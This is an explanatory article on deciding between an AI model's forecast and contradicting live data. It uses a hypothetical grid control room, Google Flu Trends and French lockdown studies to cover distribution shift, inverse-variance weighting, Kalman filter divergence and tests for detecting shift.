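# When to trust an AI model's prediction and when to trust live data that contradict it

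## Predictions, live signals and distribution shift

Organisations use AI models to predict things they cannot yet measure, such as tomorrow's hospital admissions, the chance that a borrower will default, or the electricity a country will draw at six in the evening. New data from the same hospital, loan book or grid sometimes contradict the prediction, and the organisation must decide which to trust, usually before the outcome is known. Statisticians, control engineers and machine-learning researchers have each worked on parts of this problem. Machine-learning researchers call their part distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it now receives.

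In a hypothetical control room for a national power grid, a model forecasts electricity demand of 40.0 gigawatts (GW) at 18:00, with a standard error (roughly the size of a typical miss) of 0.8 GW. At 17:00, live meter readings projected forward to 18:00 give 37.6 GW, with a standard error of 0.6 GW.

The company that runs the room is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own operations, whether or not it built the system. The operator is the person on duty, who sees the model's output and can act on it or set it aside. (In the power industry, "system operator" can also mean the whole company.) The 40.0 GW is the prediction, the model's estimate of something not yet known. The 37.6 GW is a live signal, a current measurement or report from the running operation that bears on what the model predicted. Actual demand at 18:00 is the outcome, known in machine learning as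 the label. The gap is the live signal minus the prediction, here −2.4 GW. It is known as the innovation in filtering, the mathematics of updating an estimate as measurements come in. If the operator goes by the model and the meters were right, the company pays for 2.4 GW of generation that nobody uses. If the operator goes by the meters and the model was right, the grid is 2.4 GW short.

These figures are realistic. A standard error of 0.8 GW implies an average error of about 640 MW if errors follow a bell curve. NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026), from the body that balances Britain's grid, gives a five-year average error of 608 MW for its day-ahead demand predictions for April to July. In the same months of 2026 the average was 805 MW, and the prediction for one half-hour on 1 July missed by 4.1 GW.

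### Four kinds of live evidence

Meters on the predicted quantity itself are a luxury that many deployers lack. Live evidence can be any of these:

- The model's inputs, such as temperature, cloud cover, hour and weekday. They arrive first and in bulk, but they carry no direct information about whether demand is following its usual pattern.
- The model's outputs. If predictions have run 3 GW above last year's level for a week, something has changed in the inputs or the software, though the outputs alone cannot reveal whether demand rose too.
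- Direct readings of the predicted quantity, like the metered demand at 17:00. These come closest to the target. They are still early, so the 37.6 GW contains an assumption about what people will do in the next hour.
- Outcomes that arrive late. Even a grid has some delay: National Grid, which ran the British system before NESO, published one demand figure from its operational meters and another from settlement metering once that became available.

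Elsewhere the delay is much longer. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos et al., 2026) gives the examples of fraud, which may be discovered only through a later chargeback, and loan default, which happens months after the lending decision. Deployers in those fields monitor inputs and outputs instead, although changes in inputs correlate only weakly with real losses of accuracy. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei et al., 2026) handles the delay with two clocks. Checks that need outcomes run on the slow clock, which lags the present by as long as the outcomes take to arrive, and checks that need only inputs run on the fast one. The fast clock can raise an alarm before any measure of accuracy can detect a problem, but the alarm is much harder to interpret.

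### Four explanations of a gap

Chance is the first explanation to consider because it requires no fault in the model or the meters. If their errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0 GW, and a gap of at least 2.4 GW in either direction occurs about once in sixty comparisons. A control room may compare the two figures every half-hour, or 48 times a day, so chance alone can produce such gaps often. If chance explains the gap, the response is to combine the two figures, giving more weight to the more precise one.

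Data corruption is a fault in measurement or data handling that looks like distribution shift even though the world has not changed. For example, a substation's feed drops out and the software fills the gap with zeros, making the total 2.4 GW too low. The fault can also be in the model's inputs, as when a broken thermometer makes the prediction wrong. In either case, the response is to repair the feed, keep the bad figure out of the decision and leave the model unchanged.

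If the cause is distribution shift, the meters are right and the model is running in conditions that its training data did not adequately cover. The response is to use a fallback, a simpler or more cautious way of operating, while the model is not trusted, and to rebuild the model once enough new outcomes have come in.

The remaining explanation, which is easy to overlook, is that the two figures describe different times or populations. Britain, for example, publishes two measures of demand. By the definitions in NESO's *Historic Demand Data 2025*, Transmission System Demand includes the power that stations use themselves, the power that pumps water uphill for storage, and exports through undersea cables, while National Demand excludes all three. The older notes from National Grid estimate station use at 500 MW in summer. So if the model predicts Transmission System Demand, the meters report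 National Demand and exports are 1.9 GW, the figures will differ by 0.5 + 1.9 = 2.4 GW even if both are correct. The response is to convert both figures to one definition before deciding which to believe. Even a final outcome can be recorded as two different figures. Cal Advocates' *Preliminary Analysis of California's Resiliency During the September 2022 Heat Wave* (2022), by a consumer advocate's office at the state utilities regulator, gives both 51,426 and 52,061 MW for the same record peak without explaining the difference, which is about as large as the standard error of the live signal in the invented control room.

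An engineer cannot tell from a statistical alert alone why the data changed. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a survey of 94 studies of model monitoring, imagine a shop whose logs show a sudden drop in page visits from younger users. The cause may be a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, which is harmless. It could also be a competitor's flash sale, which calls for retraining, or a silent change in a database format, which calls for a repair. To find the cause, the engineer has to look outside the data, at campaign calendars and error logs.

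A prediction can miss for several reasons at once. NESO's predictions for 22 July 2026 missed by 1,324 MW on average, and it lists weather forecast errors, changed human behaviour in unusual heat, and IT trouble as causes. On ten days that month, NESO also paid customers to use less power. These payments lower actual demand, but the day-ahead prediction does not account for them. The prediction and the outcome are therefore defined differently, and NESO corrects its accuracy figures for this afterwards.

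### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for the model's inputs and y for the outcome. Everything a model can learn from past data about how the two go together is in their joint distribution, and that splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

P(x) is how often each combination of inputs occurs, such as a hot Sunday evening. P(y|x) is how likely each level of demand is given those inputs, and a prediction relies on it. The same joint distribution also equals P(y) · P(x|y), where P(y) is how often each outcome occurs and P(x|y) is how likely each combination of inputs is given that outcome. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) classifies shifts by which of these factors change and which stay constant.

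In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. Suppose a warm September brings far more 28 °C evenings than usual, and the training data contain plenty of such evenings from past summers. Demand on a 28 °C evening has not changed, so each prediction is as sound as before. The average score may still drop. If the model's typical error is 1.2 GW on hot evenings and 0.6 GW on mild ones, and hot evenings go from a tenth of the total to half, the average error rises from 0.66 to 0.90 GW, even though the model is no less accurate on either kind of evening.

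Label shift means that P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays fixed, and it fits cases where the outcome produces the inputs. The control room might have a second model that reads heat and gas sensors on transformers and estimates the chance of a fault. Suppose one transformer in a hundred has a fault, and a certain reading is 20 times as common from faulty transformers as from healthy ones. By Bayes' rule, that reading implies a 17% chance of a fault. Then the fleet ages and five in a hundred have faults, but faulty and healthy transformers each give the same readings as before. The reading now implies a 51% chance of a fault, but the model still returns 17%. Anyone who knows the new frequency of faults can correct the estimate with simple arithmetic.

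It is hard to know which kind of shift has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), which covers estimating how common each outcome is among new cases, notes that under its assumptions the data alone cannot separate label shift from covariate shift. A rise in worrying sensor readings may mean that faults have become more common (label shift), in which case 51% is right. It may instead mean that the mix of readings has changed while each reading still implies the same chance of a fault (covariate shift), in which case 17% is right. An engineer can find out which has happened by opening a few transformers.

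Concept shift, which many papers call concept drift, is a change in P(y|x), so the same inputs now go with different outcomes. California had a clear case on 6 September 2022. According to *California consumers respond to appeals for electricity conservation during heat wave* (2022), by the US government's energy statistics agency, EIA, the state sent an emergency text to phones in hot, populous counties about an hour after demand peaked. Within five minutes, demand was more than 2,100 MW below the hour-ahead prediction, and it stayed below until 21:00, when it rose above the prediction. The temperature and the hour matched the prediction's inputs, but people had switched things off. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. EIA's figure is the gap between demand and the prediction, so it includes any error the prediction already had. The grid operator's own first estimate,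 reported by Cal Advocates, was a drop of 2,000 MW over 20 to 30 minutes.

Covariate shift is the only one of the three that can leave every prediction sound. Concept shift may leave some predictions sound, as when weekday habits change and Sunday habits do not, but the model stays wrong on the affected inputs until somebody changes it.

Whether a change counts as concept shift also depends on what the model receives. If "emergency text sent" were added to the inputs, the California evening would be a change in P(x), because that input had hardly ever occurred before. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, list unrecorded factors among the causes of a changed relation between inputs and outcome, along with changes in measurement error and user behaviour. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts*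 (2024), such changes are common in tabular data because tables leave variables out. Wind farms on local networks are a standing example for power grids, since National Grid could not see their output and had to estimate it. They reduce metered demand on windy days, and a model with no wind input would have no explanation for the drop.

### Why data corruption is not shift

Suppose that on a summer evening each extra degree adds 0.8 GW of air conditioning demand, and a thermometer feed has started reading 3 °C too high. The model predicts 40.0 GW, but it would have predicted 37.6 GW from the true temperature. The meters correctly show 37.6 GW, and the gap of −2.4 GW comes from the thermometer feed rather than a defect in the model.

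Suppose the deployer now retrains the model on several weeks of faulty readings. The new version learns that each recorded temperature goes with 2.4 GW less demand than it used to. Its predictions match the meters again and the alarms stop. Then a technician replaces the thermometer, recorded temperatures fall back to the true ones, and the retrained model predicts 2.4 GW too little demand every hot evening. The error now risks a shortage, whereas the earlier one risked waste. A fault in the demand meters would be worse. If they read 2.4 GW low and the deployer retrains the model on those readings, its predictions will match them, and the gap that would have exposed the fault will disappear.

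The model receives only recorded inputs, x*, never the true inputs, x. Leest and colleagues, in their study of shift with missing outcomes, treat the step from x to x* as a separate mechanism, which can fail while P(x) and P(y|x) stay the same. Their example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. A database join fails and replaces some users' activity counts with zeros. Many of these users are as active as before and don't plan to leave, so the share who leave falls among users with a recorded zero. This change in the relation between recorded activity and leaving looks just like concept shift, although nobody's behavior has changed.

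The same study measured how a wrong guess about the cause affects estimates of a model's accuracy (an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1). The researchers estimated the score without new outcomes by reweighting old cases until their inputs resembled the new ones, a method that assumes the population has really changed. When users really had become less active, the estimate was off by 0.01. When a simulated join failure had zeroed half the rows, it was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that nothing had happened. A second method, which assumes that the records changed but the people did not, was off by 0.05 under the join failure and by 0.41 under the real change. These were simulated faults in one churn model, so the sizes of the errors will not carry over to a power grid, but the pattern follows from the two methods' assumptions.

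The monitoring survey by Leest and colleagues classes data corruption as "unnatural drift", a kind of distribution shift. Sadeghian and colleagues treat it separately because adapting to it is "an error rather than a repair". Their convention is more useful to a deployer, since the remedy lies in the data pipeline. In their own tests, however, policies that simply kept retraining scored better overall on the data stream designated for corruption than their scheme, which detects trouble and returns to an earlier version of the model. Retraining on corrupted data always teaches the model something false about the world, but other mistakes can do more harm.

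### A heatwave hotter than the training data

Suppose instead that the thermometers are accurate and the evening really is 40 °C. The hottest evening in the training data was 36 °C, with demand of 36.8 GW. Up to that temperature, each degree added 0.8 GW, and the model extends this trend to predict 36.8 + 4 × 0.8 = 40.0 GW. But if all air conditioners are running at maximum power by 37 °C, demand stops rising at 36.8 + 0.8 = 37.6 GW, which matches the meter readings.

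One could call this covariate shift, on the view that a single curve always linked heat to demand and that it bends at 37 °C, above the temperatures in the training data. Only the inputs would then have moved, but the prediction would still be unsound, so covariate shift is reassuring only inside the range of the training data. One could also call it concept shift, on the view that the relation was 0.8 GW per degree and no longer holds.

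Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual definition of concept shift cannot settle this. It compares the old and new P(y|x) at the same x, but old data determine P(y|x) only at the inputs they contain. The old data have no records at 40 °C, so the old relation could take any value there without contradicting them. An average over such inputs is therefore arbitrary, and no amount of old data can be used to estimate it.

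Cai and colleagues accept the limit and compare relations only on inputs that old and new data share. Let R_old(x) be the model's expected error at input x under the old relation and R_new(x) the same under the new one, and let E mean an average over the old, shared or new inputs. The rise in error then splits into three parts:

E_new[R_new] − E_old[R_old] = (E_shared[R_old] − E_old[R_old]) + E_shared[R_new − R_old] + (E_new[R_new] − E_shared[R_new])

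The first bracket grows when hard but familiar cases become more frequent, as in the warm September. The middle term measures the effect of the changed relation, and the last bracket measures the loss on inputs that are rare or absent in the old data. The motivating example in Cai and colleagues' paper is a model that predicts who has a job. It is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The two populations overlap enough for the split to help in choosing a remedy. At 40 °C there is almost no overlap, and nearly all the extra error falls in the last bracket. Cai and colleagues attribute that error to a change in inputs, but the bracket is calculated with the new relation, so it also includes the effect of any change in behaviour that appears only above 36 °C.

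Chen and Xia propose a different method: match each new input with nearby old ones and compare the outcomes of the pairs. They can do this even when the old and new inputs don't overlap, and they use the result to put a ceiling on how badly a model can do. But the operator can't use it to tell whether the old relation between temperature and demand still holds. If the 40 °C evening is matched with the 36 °C one, the difference in demand is 3.2 GW if the straight line held and only 0.8 GW if demand flattened, so the measure is larger when the old relation survived. Calculating it also requires outcomes from the heatwave.

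Real heatwaves do seem to mix different kinds of shift. In June 2026, a month of record heat in Britain, day-ahead demand predictions had an average error of 922 MW, against a five-year average of 546 MW. NESO blamed difficulty predicting solar output and changes in consumer behaviour. It is also hard to know in advance whether predictions will be too high or too low. *Interpretable Load Forecasting via Representation Learning of Geo-distributed Meteorological Factors* (2025) describes peaks that grow under prolonged heat, so that models predict too little, whereas California's emergency text left the prediction too high. A deployer could remove part of the apparent concept shift by adding the length of the hot spell to the model's inputs.

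That is work for the following winter. According to *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026), methods that update a model during an event can be unreliable because informative samples are scarce, outcomes may come late and rapid updates can be unstable. So at 17:00 the operator has a forecast extrapolated four degrees beyond the model's data and a meter reading taken in the heat. The model's standard error of 0.8 GW came from cooler evenings and is probably too small at 40 °C.

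## Combining a prediction with a live signal

At 17:00 the operator has a prediction of 40.0 GW and a live signal of 37.6 GW, and must choose a single number for scheduling generation. If both sources are working properly, a weighted average of the two has a smaller typical error than even the more accurate source alone. The right weights depend only on how large each source's errors usually are. The method's weak point is its reliance on these error estimates, because distribution shift can double a model's errors while the standard error printed beside the prediction stays at 0.8 GW.

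### Inverse-variance weighting

Let m be the prediction, with standard error σ_m, and s the live signal, with standard error σ_s. If w is the weight on the live signal, then

combined estimate = (1 − w) · m + w · s = m + w · (s − m)

In the form on the right, the operator starts from the prediction and moves a fraction w of the way toward the live figure. The two weights add up to 1 because when the two figures are identical, the combined figure should be the same.

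Assume for now that neither source runs systematically high or low, and that their errors are unrelated. The variance of an estimate is the square of its standard error. To get the variance of the combination, multiply each source's variance by the square of its weight and add the results:

variance = (1 − w)² · σ_m² + w² · σ_s²

This is lowest where its slope, −2(1 − w)σ_m² + 2wσ_s², equals zero, which gives

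w = σ_m² / (σ_m² + σ_s²)

Each source's weight is then proportional to 1 divided by its variance, which is why the method is called inverse-variance weighting. With that w, the variance of the combination is σ_m²σ_s² / (σ_m² + σ_s²), which is always smaller than either source's variance. Pei, Fussell and colleagues (2017) point out in *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* that the derivation uses only the variances, so the errors need not follow a bell curve.

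In the control room, the prediction has a variance of 0.8² = 0.64 and the live signal has a variance of 0.6² = 0.36. The live signal therefore gets a weight of 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.36) = 0.64 and the prediction gets 0.36. The combined estimate is 40.0 − 0.64 × 2.4 = 38.46 GW, with a standard error of √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48 GW. The meters alone have a standard error of 0.60 GW, so including the prediction helps even though it is less accurate. A plain average gives 38.8 GW with a standard error of 0.50 GW, so small mistakes in the weights add very little error.

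The formula for the variance does not include the gap between the two sources, so the standard error would be 0.48 GW whether they differed by 0.1 GW or by 10 GW. The operator therefore needs a separate check on whether they differ by too much.

### Testing the gap

The gap is 2.4 times its expected spread of 1.0 GW. Under a bell curve, that gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.016, the one-in-sixty chance given earlier. If the true value is 38.46 GW, the model is 1.5 GW too high and the meters are 0.9 GW too low at the same moment, which can happen but not often.

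A low p-value is evidence that at least one of the following assumptions is false, but it doesn't show which: both standard errors are right, neither source is biased, their errors are unrelated, and both figures measure the same thing.

The probability that something is wrong depends on how often things go wrong to begin with, so a p-value of 0.016 does not mean that this probability is 98.4%. Suppose that on one evening in twenty, shift doubles the model's true standard error to 1.6 GW. A gap of 2.4 GW is about 3.9 times as likely on such an evening as on a normal one, so seeing it raises the probability of shift from 5% to 17%. On the 40 °C evening, the operator might reasonably start at 50%, and the same gap, with the same p-value, would raise that to 80%.

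A small gap is also weak evidence that the model is right. If the model were 1 GW too high, the gap would be significant at the usual 5% level only about one time in six. A run of gaps in the same direction is far better evidence of a problem than any single gap, and there are formal tests for whether a model's stated error still holds as outcomes come in.

### When shift has made the model worse

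Now suppose the heat really has doubled the model's standard error, to 1.6 GW. Its variance is then 2.56, and the weight on the live signal rises to 2.56 / (2.56 + 0.36) = 0.88. The combined estimate falls to 37.9 GW, with a standard error of 0.56 GW. The expected spread of the gap is now 1.7 GW, so a gap of 2.4 GW is not unusual (p = 0.16). The model's weight has dropped from 0.36 to 0.12, but a deployer who switched the model off entirely would still lose a little accuracy.

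Suppose instead that the operator doesn't notice the shift and keeps the old weights. The combined estimate stays at 38.46 GW with a stated standard error of 0.48 GW, but its true standard error is 0.69 GW, which is worse than the 0.60 GW from the meters alone. With these weights, the combined estimate is less accurate than the meters alone once the model's true standard error exceeds about 1.3 GW.

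If the size of the model's error is uncertain, it is better to overstate it than to understate it. An operator who assumes an error of 1.6 GW when it is really 0.8 GW gets a combined estimate with a standard error of 0.54 GW instead of the 0.48 GW that was possible. Assuming 0.8 GW when the error is really 1.6 GW gives a standard error of 0.69 GW instead of 0.56 GW.

### The Kalman filter

New readings keep arriving through the evening. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán invented in 1960, repeats the weighting step for each one. In the control room, each round would go like this:

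1. Use the model to calculate how much demand will change over the next half-hour, and add that change to the last combined estimate. Add a variance Q to the estimate's variance, to allow for error in the calculated change.
2. Take the new reading, find the gap, and move the estimate by w times the gap. Engineers call w the Kalman gain. Multiply the variance by (1 − w), because the reading has made the estimate more precise.

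The choice of Q determines how much weight the filter gives to readings in the long run. The update at 17:00 reduces the variance from 0.64 to 0.23. If the model's half-hourly changes have a standard error of 0.64 GW, then Q is 0.64², or 0.41. Adding this brings the variance back to 0.64, so the next reading also gets a weight of 0.64, and this can repeat indefinitely.

But if an engineer sets Q to zero, which assumes that the model calculates every change perfectly, the variance can only fall. The weights on successive readings are 0.64, 0.39 and 0.28. After a day of half-hourly readings, the weight is 0.02 and the stated standard error is 0.09 GW. Suppose people's habits changed at the start of that day, so that demand falls by 0.1 GW more every half-hour than the model calculates. Ignoring random meter noise, the filter's estimate is 2.4 GW too high by the end of the day, compared with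 0.06 GW if Q had been 0.41.

Engineers call this filter divergence. *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (2017), a review of how weather and ocean scientists combine models with measurements, describes it as a filter's estimate departing so far from the truth that new measurements can no longer correct it. This usually happens because the filter repeatedly understates its own error. A gap test can make things worse. If the filter's stated standard error is 0.09 GW, the expected spread of the gap is about 0.6 GW, so an accurate meter reading 2.4 GW below the estimate is off by four times that spread. A rule that rejects any gap of more than three times the spread would discard the only evidence that could correct the filter.

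*Correcting public opinion trends through Bayesian data assimilation* (2021), which applies these methods to opinion on Brexit, gives two warning signs: a gain that tends to zero, and gaps that fall mostly on one side. It advises overestimating the model's error rather than underestimating it, and setting a minimum for the gain where possible. In the control room, a minimum of 0.2 would have held the day's error to 0.4 GW instead of 2.4 GW. That seems a good trade for a grid, even though on days when the model really is perfect, the estimate would follow more of the meters' noise and its standard error would be 0.20 GW rather than 0.09 GW.

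A sensible Q does not remove the problem when the relation between the readings and the estimated quantity is nonlinear, because the filter then has to approximate the gain. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration* (2024) shows that errors in this approximation tend to make the stated error too small. Its remedy is to redo the approximation after each update and withdraw the update if it does not help. *Probe Sets for Nonlinear Kalman Filtering* (2026) calculates the gain from several points around the prediction instead of one. For quadratic relations, the paper proves that using several points does better once the true error variance is at least twice the stated one.

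France's first COVID-19 lockdown tested the same idea on a real grid. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, started from a model that adds up the effects of temperature, calendar and recent demand. Its average error rose from 1.39% before lockdown to 4.83% in the first month. The researchers gave each effect a multiplier, which a Kalman filter adjusted as new demand data came in. With Q at zero, the error was 4.81%, barely below the error without the filter. Using the same data and underlying model, they then raised the filter's stated uncertainty once, at the start of the lockdown, and the error fell to 2.79%.

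The researchers knew the date of the lockdown, so they could apply the increase at exactly the right time. A deployer without such a date could instead add a little uncertainty at every step, which gave an error of 3.66% in the same month. The study also used observed temperatures rather than predicted ones, so all these errors are probably smaller than they would have been in a working control room.

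### When the prediction deserves more weight

The same formula gives more weight to the model whenever the live signal is poor. Suppose the operator carries the 14:00 meter readings forward to 18:00. Demand can change a lot in those four hours, so say the standard error of this live signal is 1.6 GW. Its weight is then 0.64 / (0.64 + 2.56) = 0.2, and a gap of −2.4 GW moves the estimate only to 39.5 GW. For demand next Tuesday, this evening's reading adds almost nothing to what the model already takes from recent demand.

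Noise and missing reports work the same way. If a third of the substations have not reported yet, somebody has to guess their demand, and the live signal's standard error should include the error in that guess. A late reading is accurate for an earlier time, so its standard error for the present has to allow for any change since then. In each case, the instrument's own accuracy, perhaps 0.1 GW, is too small to use as the standard error, because the figure also depends on guesses with much larger errors.

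### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, is a well-known example of a prediction that was available before the official data. It used how often people searched for certain terms to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, and its estimate was ready as soon as each week ended. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiles the official figures from the reports of nearly 3,000 healthcare providers. It publishes a first count about six days after the week ends and revises it for weeks afterwards.

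*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season, and in early 2013 they were more than double the official share of doctor visits for flu-like illness. Each week's error helped predict the next week's, so much of the error was correctable.

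Lazer and colleagues mainly suspect changes to Google's search engine. In 2011 Google began suggesting additional search terms, and in 2012 it began returning possible diagnoses when people searched for symptoms such as a fever. Both changes could increase flu searches without any increase in flu, which would be concept shift. A media panic may have added to the error in the last season, but it can't explain two years of overestimates. The evidence for the search-engine explanation is indirect because Google never published the terms in its model. The researchers had to use similar terms, and found that searches for flu treatments rose and fell with the model's errors.

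"The Parable of Google Flu" compared Google's estimates of flu prevalence with two alternatives. One used only delayed official counts and the time of year. The other added Google's estimate and its recent errors. Even three-week-old official counts were more accurate than Google's estimates, and the combination was more accurate than either alone.

Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, object that such comparisons make the official data look better than they were, because they use final counts that nobody had at the time. They repeated the comparison with the CDC's incomplete first counts, predicting one week ahead. They combined the two sources in a regression on Google's estimates and the official counts from the preceding weeks.

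| Comparison | Google alone | Official counts alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazer and colleagues, mean absolute error | 0.486 | 0.311 | 0.232 |
| Kandula and Shaman, mean squared error, four seasons without 2012–13 | 0.382 | 0.301 | 0.215 |
| Kandula and Shaman, mean squared error, 2012–13 season | 5.753 | 0.431 | 0.617 |

(The first row is on a different scale from the other two, so only figures within a row are comparable.)

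Accounting for the objection narrows Google's deficit but does not reverse it. In most seasons the combination was the most accurate of the three on either set of data. In 2012–13, when Google's model failed worst, the combination had almost nine-tenths less error than the model but was still less accurate than the official counts alone. The regression was fitted mostly to earlier seasons, when Google's estimates deserved more weight. The control room has the same problem if it keeps its old weights after the model's error has doubled.

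Kandula and Shaman's results also support the advice on poor readings. In one of the ten regions they studied, predictions from the incomplete official counts had a squared error of 0.714, compared with 0.601 for Google's estimate. In every region, the official counts were less useful for predicting further ahead. Predictions from the counts alone had a squared error of 0.327 one week ahead and 1.199 four weeks ahead.

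How much the search data added depends on what it is compared with. Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, found that adding Google's estimates to past official counts cut the average error by 16.0% to 52.7%. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, tested the simplest rule they could think of, that this week's share equals last week's official count. Over 2007 to 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google. With first-release counts, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42, respectively.

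Katsikopoulos and colleagues see this as a point in favour of simple rules. Castle, in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, doubts that simplicity helped and suggests adaptability as an alternative explanation. The French results favour Castle's explanation, since a complicated model did well there once it could adapt quickly. Under either explanation, a deployer can run the last-count rule beside any model with little extra work, and has reason to doubt a model that predicts less accurately than the rule for weeks on end.

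### Unknown errors and shared errors

This calculation needs the model's standard error for this particular evening, and shift makes that figure unknown. One could try to estimate it from the gap between the prediction and the meter reading. If the meters are as good as stated, a gap of 2.4 GW suggests a model variance of 2.4² − 0.36 = 5.4, a weight of 0.94 on the meters, and an estimate of 37.75 GW. But one could equally hold the model's error fixed and attribute the excess error to the meters. Their variance would then be 2.4² − 0.64 = 5.12, their weight 0.11, and the estimate 39.73 GW. A single gap can't show which source got worse, and the two assumptions give estimates about 2 GW apart.

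The objection is right that the formula can't diagnose anything. But this matters less if the operator has separate grounds for thinking that the meters are sound. The combined estimate would then lie between 37.6 and 38.5 GW for any model standard error of 0.8 GW or more, so a rough guess at that error is good enough. The more important question is whether the meters are faulty, and the operator has to answer it with other evidence.

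Shift also tends to push a model's errors in one direction, and the formula assumes no such bias. If the direction is unknown, the operator can treat the possible bias as extra variance. Doubling the standard error from 0.8 to 1.6 GW allows for a typical bias of about 1.4 GW. If recent outcomes show the direction of the bias, subtracting it is better. Lazer and colleagues' combination could do this because it included Google's recent errors.

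The other objection is that the two sources may share errors. The live signal's assumption about the next hour may come from the same weather service that supplies the model. The French model also takes the previous day's and the previous week's metered demand as inputs, so a lasting meter fault would affect both sources. If r is the correlation between their errors, the best weight on the live signal becomes

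w = (σ_m² − r·σ_m·σ_s) / (σ_m² + σ_s² − 2r·σ_m·σ_s)

With r = 0.5, the best weight on the live signal rises from 0.64 to 0.77 and the estimate is 38.15 GW. Its standard error is 0.58 GW, hardly better than the meters alone. Keeping the old weight of 0.64 would give about the same standard error. The more serious problem is that the operator believes the standard error is 0.48 GW and so holds too little generation in reserve. At r = 0.75, the best weight on the live signal is 1, and the model adds nothing.

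Shared errors also distort the gap test, because subtracting one source from the other cancels them. With r = 0.5, the expected spread of the gap is only 0.72 GW, and a gap of 2.4 GW would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. An error that both sources share in full, such as both being 2 GW too high, produces no gap.

The lockdown study gives some evidence of how much this matters, although it combined several predictions rather than a prediction and a meter reading. At the start of the lockdown, nearly all the models predicted too much demand, so averaging them could not remove the error. Obst and colleagues then added a crude model that treated every day as a Saturday. Its error was 6.09%, the worst of any model in the mix, but it predicted too little demand, which partly offset the others' error. Adding it cut the error of the weighted mix from 3.01% to 2.54% in the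 first month. In the following weeks, after the better models had adapted and the shared error had shrunk, including the Saturday model raised the mix's error slightly, from 1.44% to 1.49%.

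## Detecting shift before outcomes are known

How much to trust a prediction depends on how large the model's errors are now, but the outcomes that would show this are not yet known. Until they are, many monitoring methods look for changes in the model's inputs and outputs. A change in either does not show that the model has become less accurate unless the deployer also assumes something about how inputs relate to outcomes.

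### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A two-sample test measures how much two sets of records differ, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. One version trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones. In the control room it would go like this:

1. Take the inputs (temperature, cloud cover, hour and weekday) for 400 half-hours from the training data and for the 400 most recent half-hours. The test does not need outcomes.
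2. Mark each record as old or new, and set aside half of each group.
3. Train a classifier on the remaining records to predict the mark.
4. Run the classifier on the 400 records set aside and count its correct answers. If nothing has changed, it can only guess, so the count should be about 200, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10.
5. Raise an alarm if the count is improbably high. By chance, 230 or more correct answers would occur about once in 600 tests.

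The engineer can then look at the records that the classifier most confidently marked as new. If nearly all of them are above 30 °C, the change is in that temperature range.

If the old records cover the whole year and the new ones cover a week in September, the classifier can separate them by season, and the alarm is useless. Records from past Septembers are a fairer comparison. The one-in-600 figure holds only if the records are independent, but 400 half-hours span only about eight days, and the readings from one hot afternoon are nearly identical. The true false-alarm rate could be much higher. Keeping each day's records together when setting some aside for testing helps, although it leaves only about four new days to test on.

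Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does the same job without a classifier. It uses a similarity score k, which is 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If nothing has changed, an old record is as similar to a new one as to another old one, and the result is close to zero. To find out how large a value chance can produce, the engineer shuffles all the records into two random groups and recalculates, say 999 times. If nine of the shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (9 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.01.

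Both tests also work on the model's outputs. The demand model predicts a single number for each record, so a simpler method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, is enough. For every level of demand, it compares the share of old predictions below that level with the share of new ones, and takes the largest difference. If 50% of the old predictions and 70% of the new ones are below 35 GW, and the difference is smaller everywhere else, the result is 0.20. With 200 independent predictions in each group, a result above about 0.14 is significant at the 5% level. A model that chooses among ten categories produces ten probabilities, each of which needs its own KS test. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the engineer raises an alarm only if at least one of the ten p-values is below 0.005.

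### How much data the tests need

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) was an early large comparison of these methods on handwritten digits and small photographs. The researchers altered the images in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating them or removing many examples of one category, and tested samples of 10 to 10,000 images. KS tests on the outputs of an ordinary image classifier did best overall. They detected 47% of the shifts from 100 images and 79% from 10,000, compared with 21% and 67% for the test that trains a classifier to separate old images from new ones. Even with 10,000 images, the KS tests missed almost half of the small alterations.

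That ranking has not held up everywhere. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023) found that classifier-based tests were clearly the best at detecting a change in the mix of patients, while KS tests on outputs were usually weaker. A new mix of patients does not always change a model's predictions systematically, and a test on outputs can detect only the shifts that do. Deployers seldom know which kind of shift is coming, so it makes sense to test both inputs and outputs and accept some extra false alarms.

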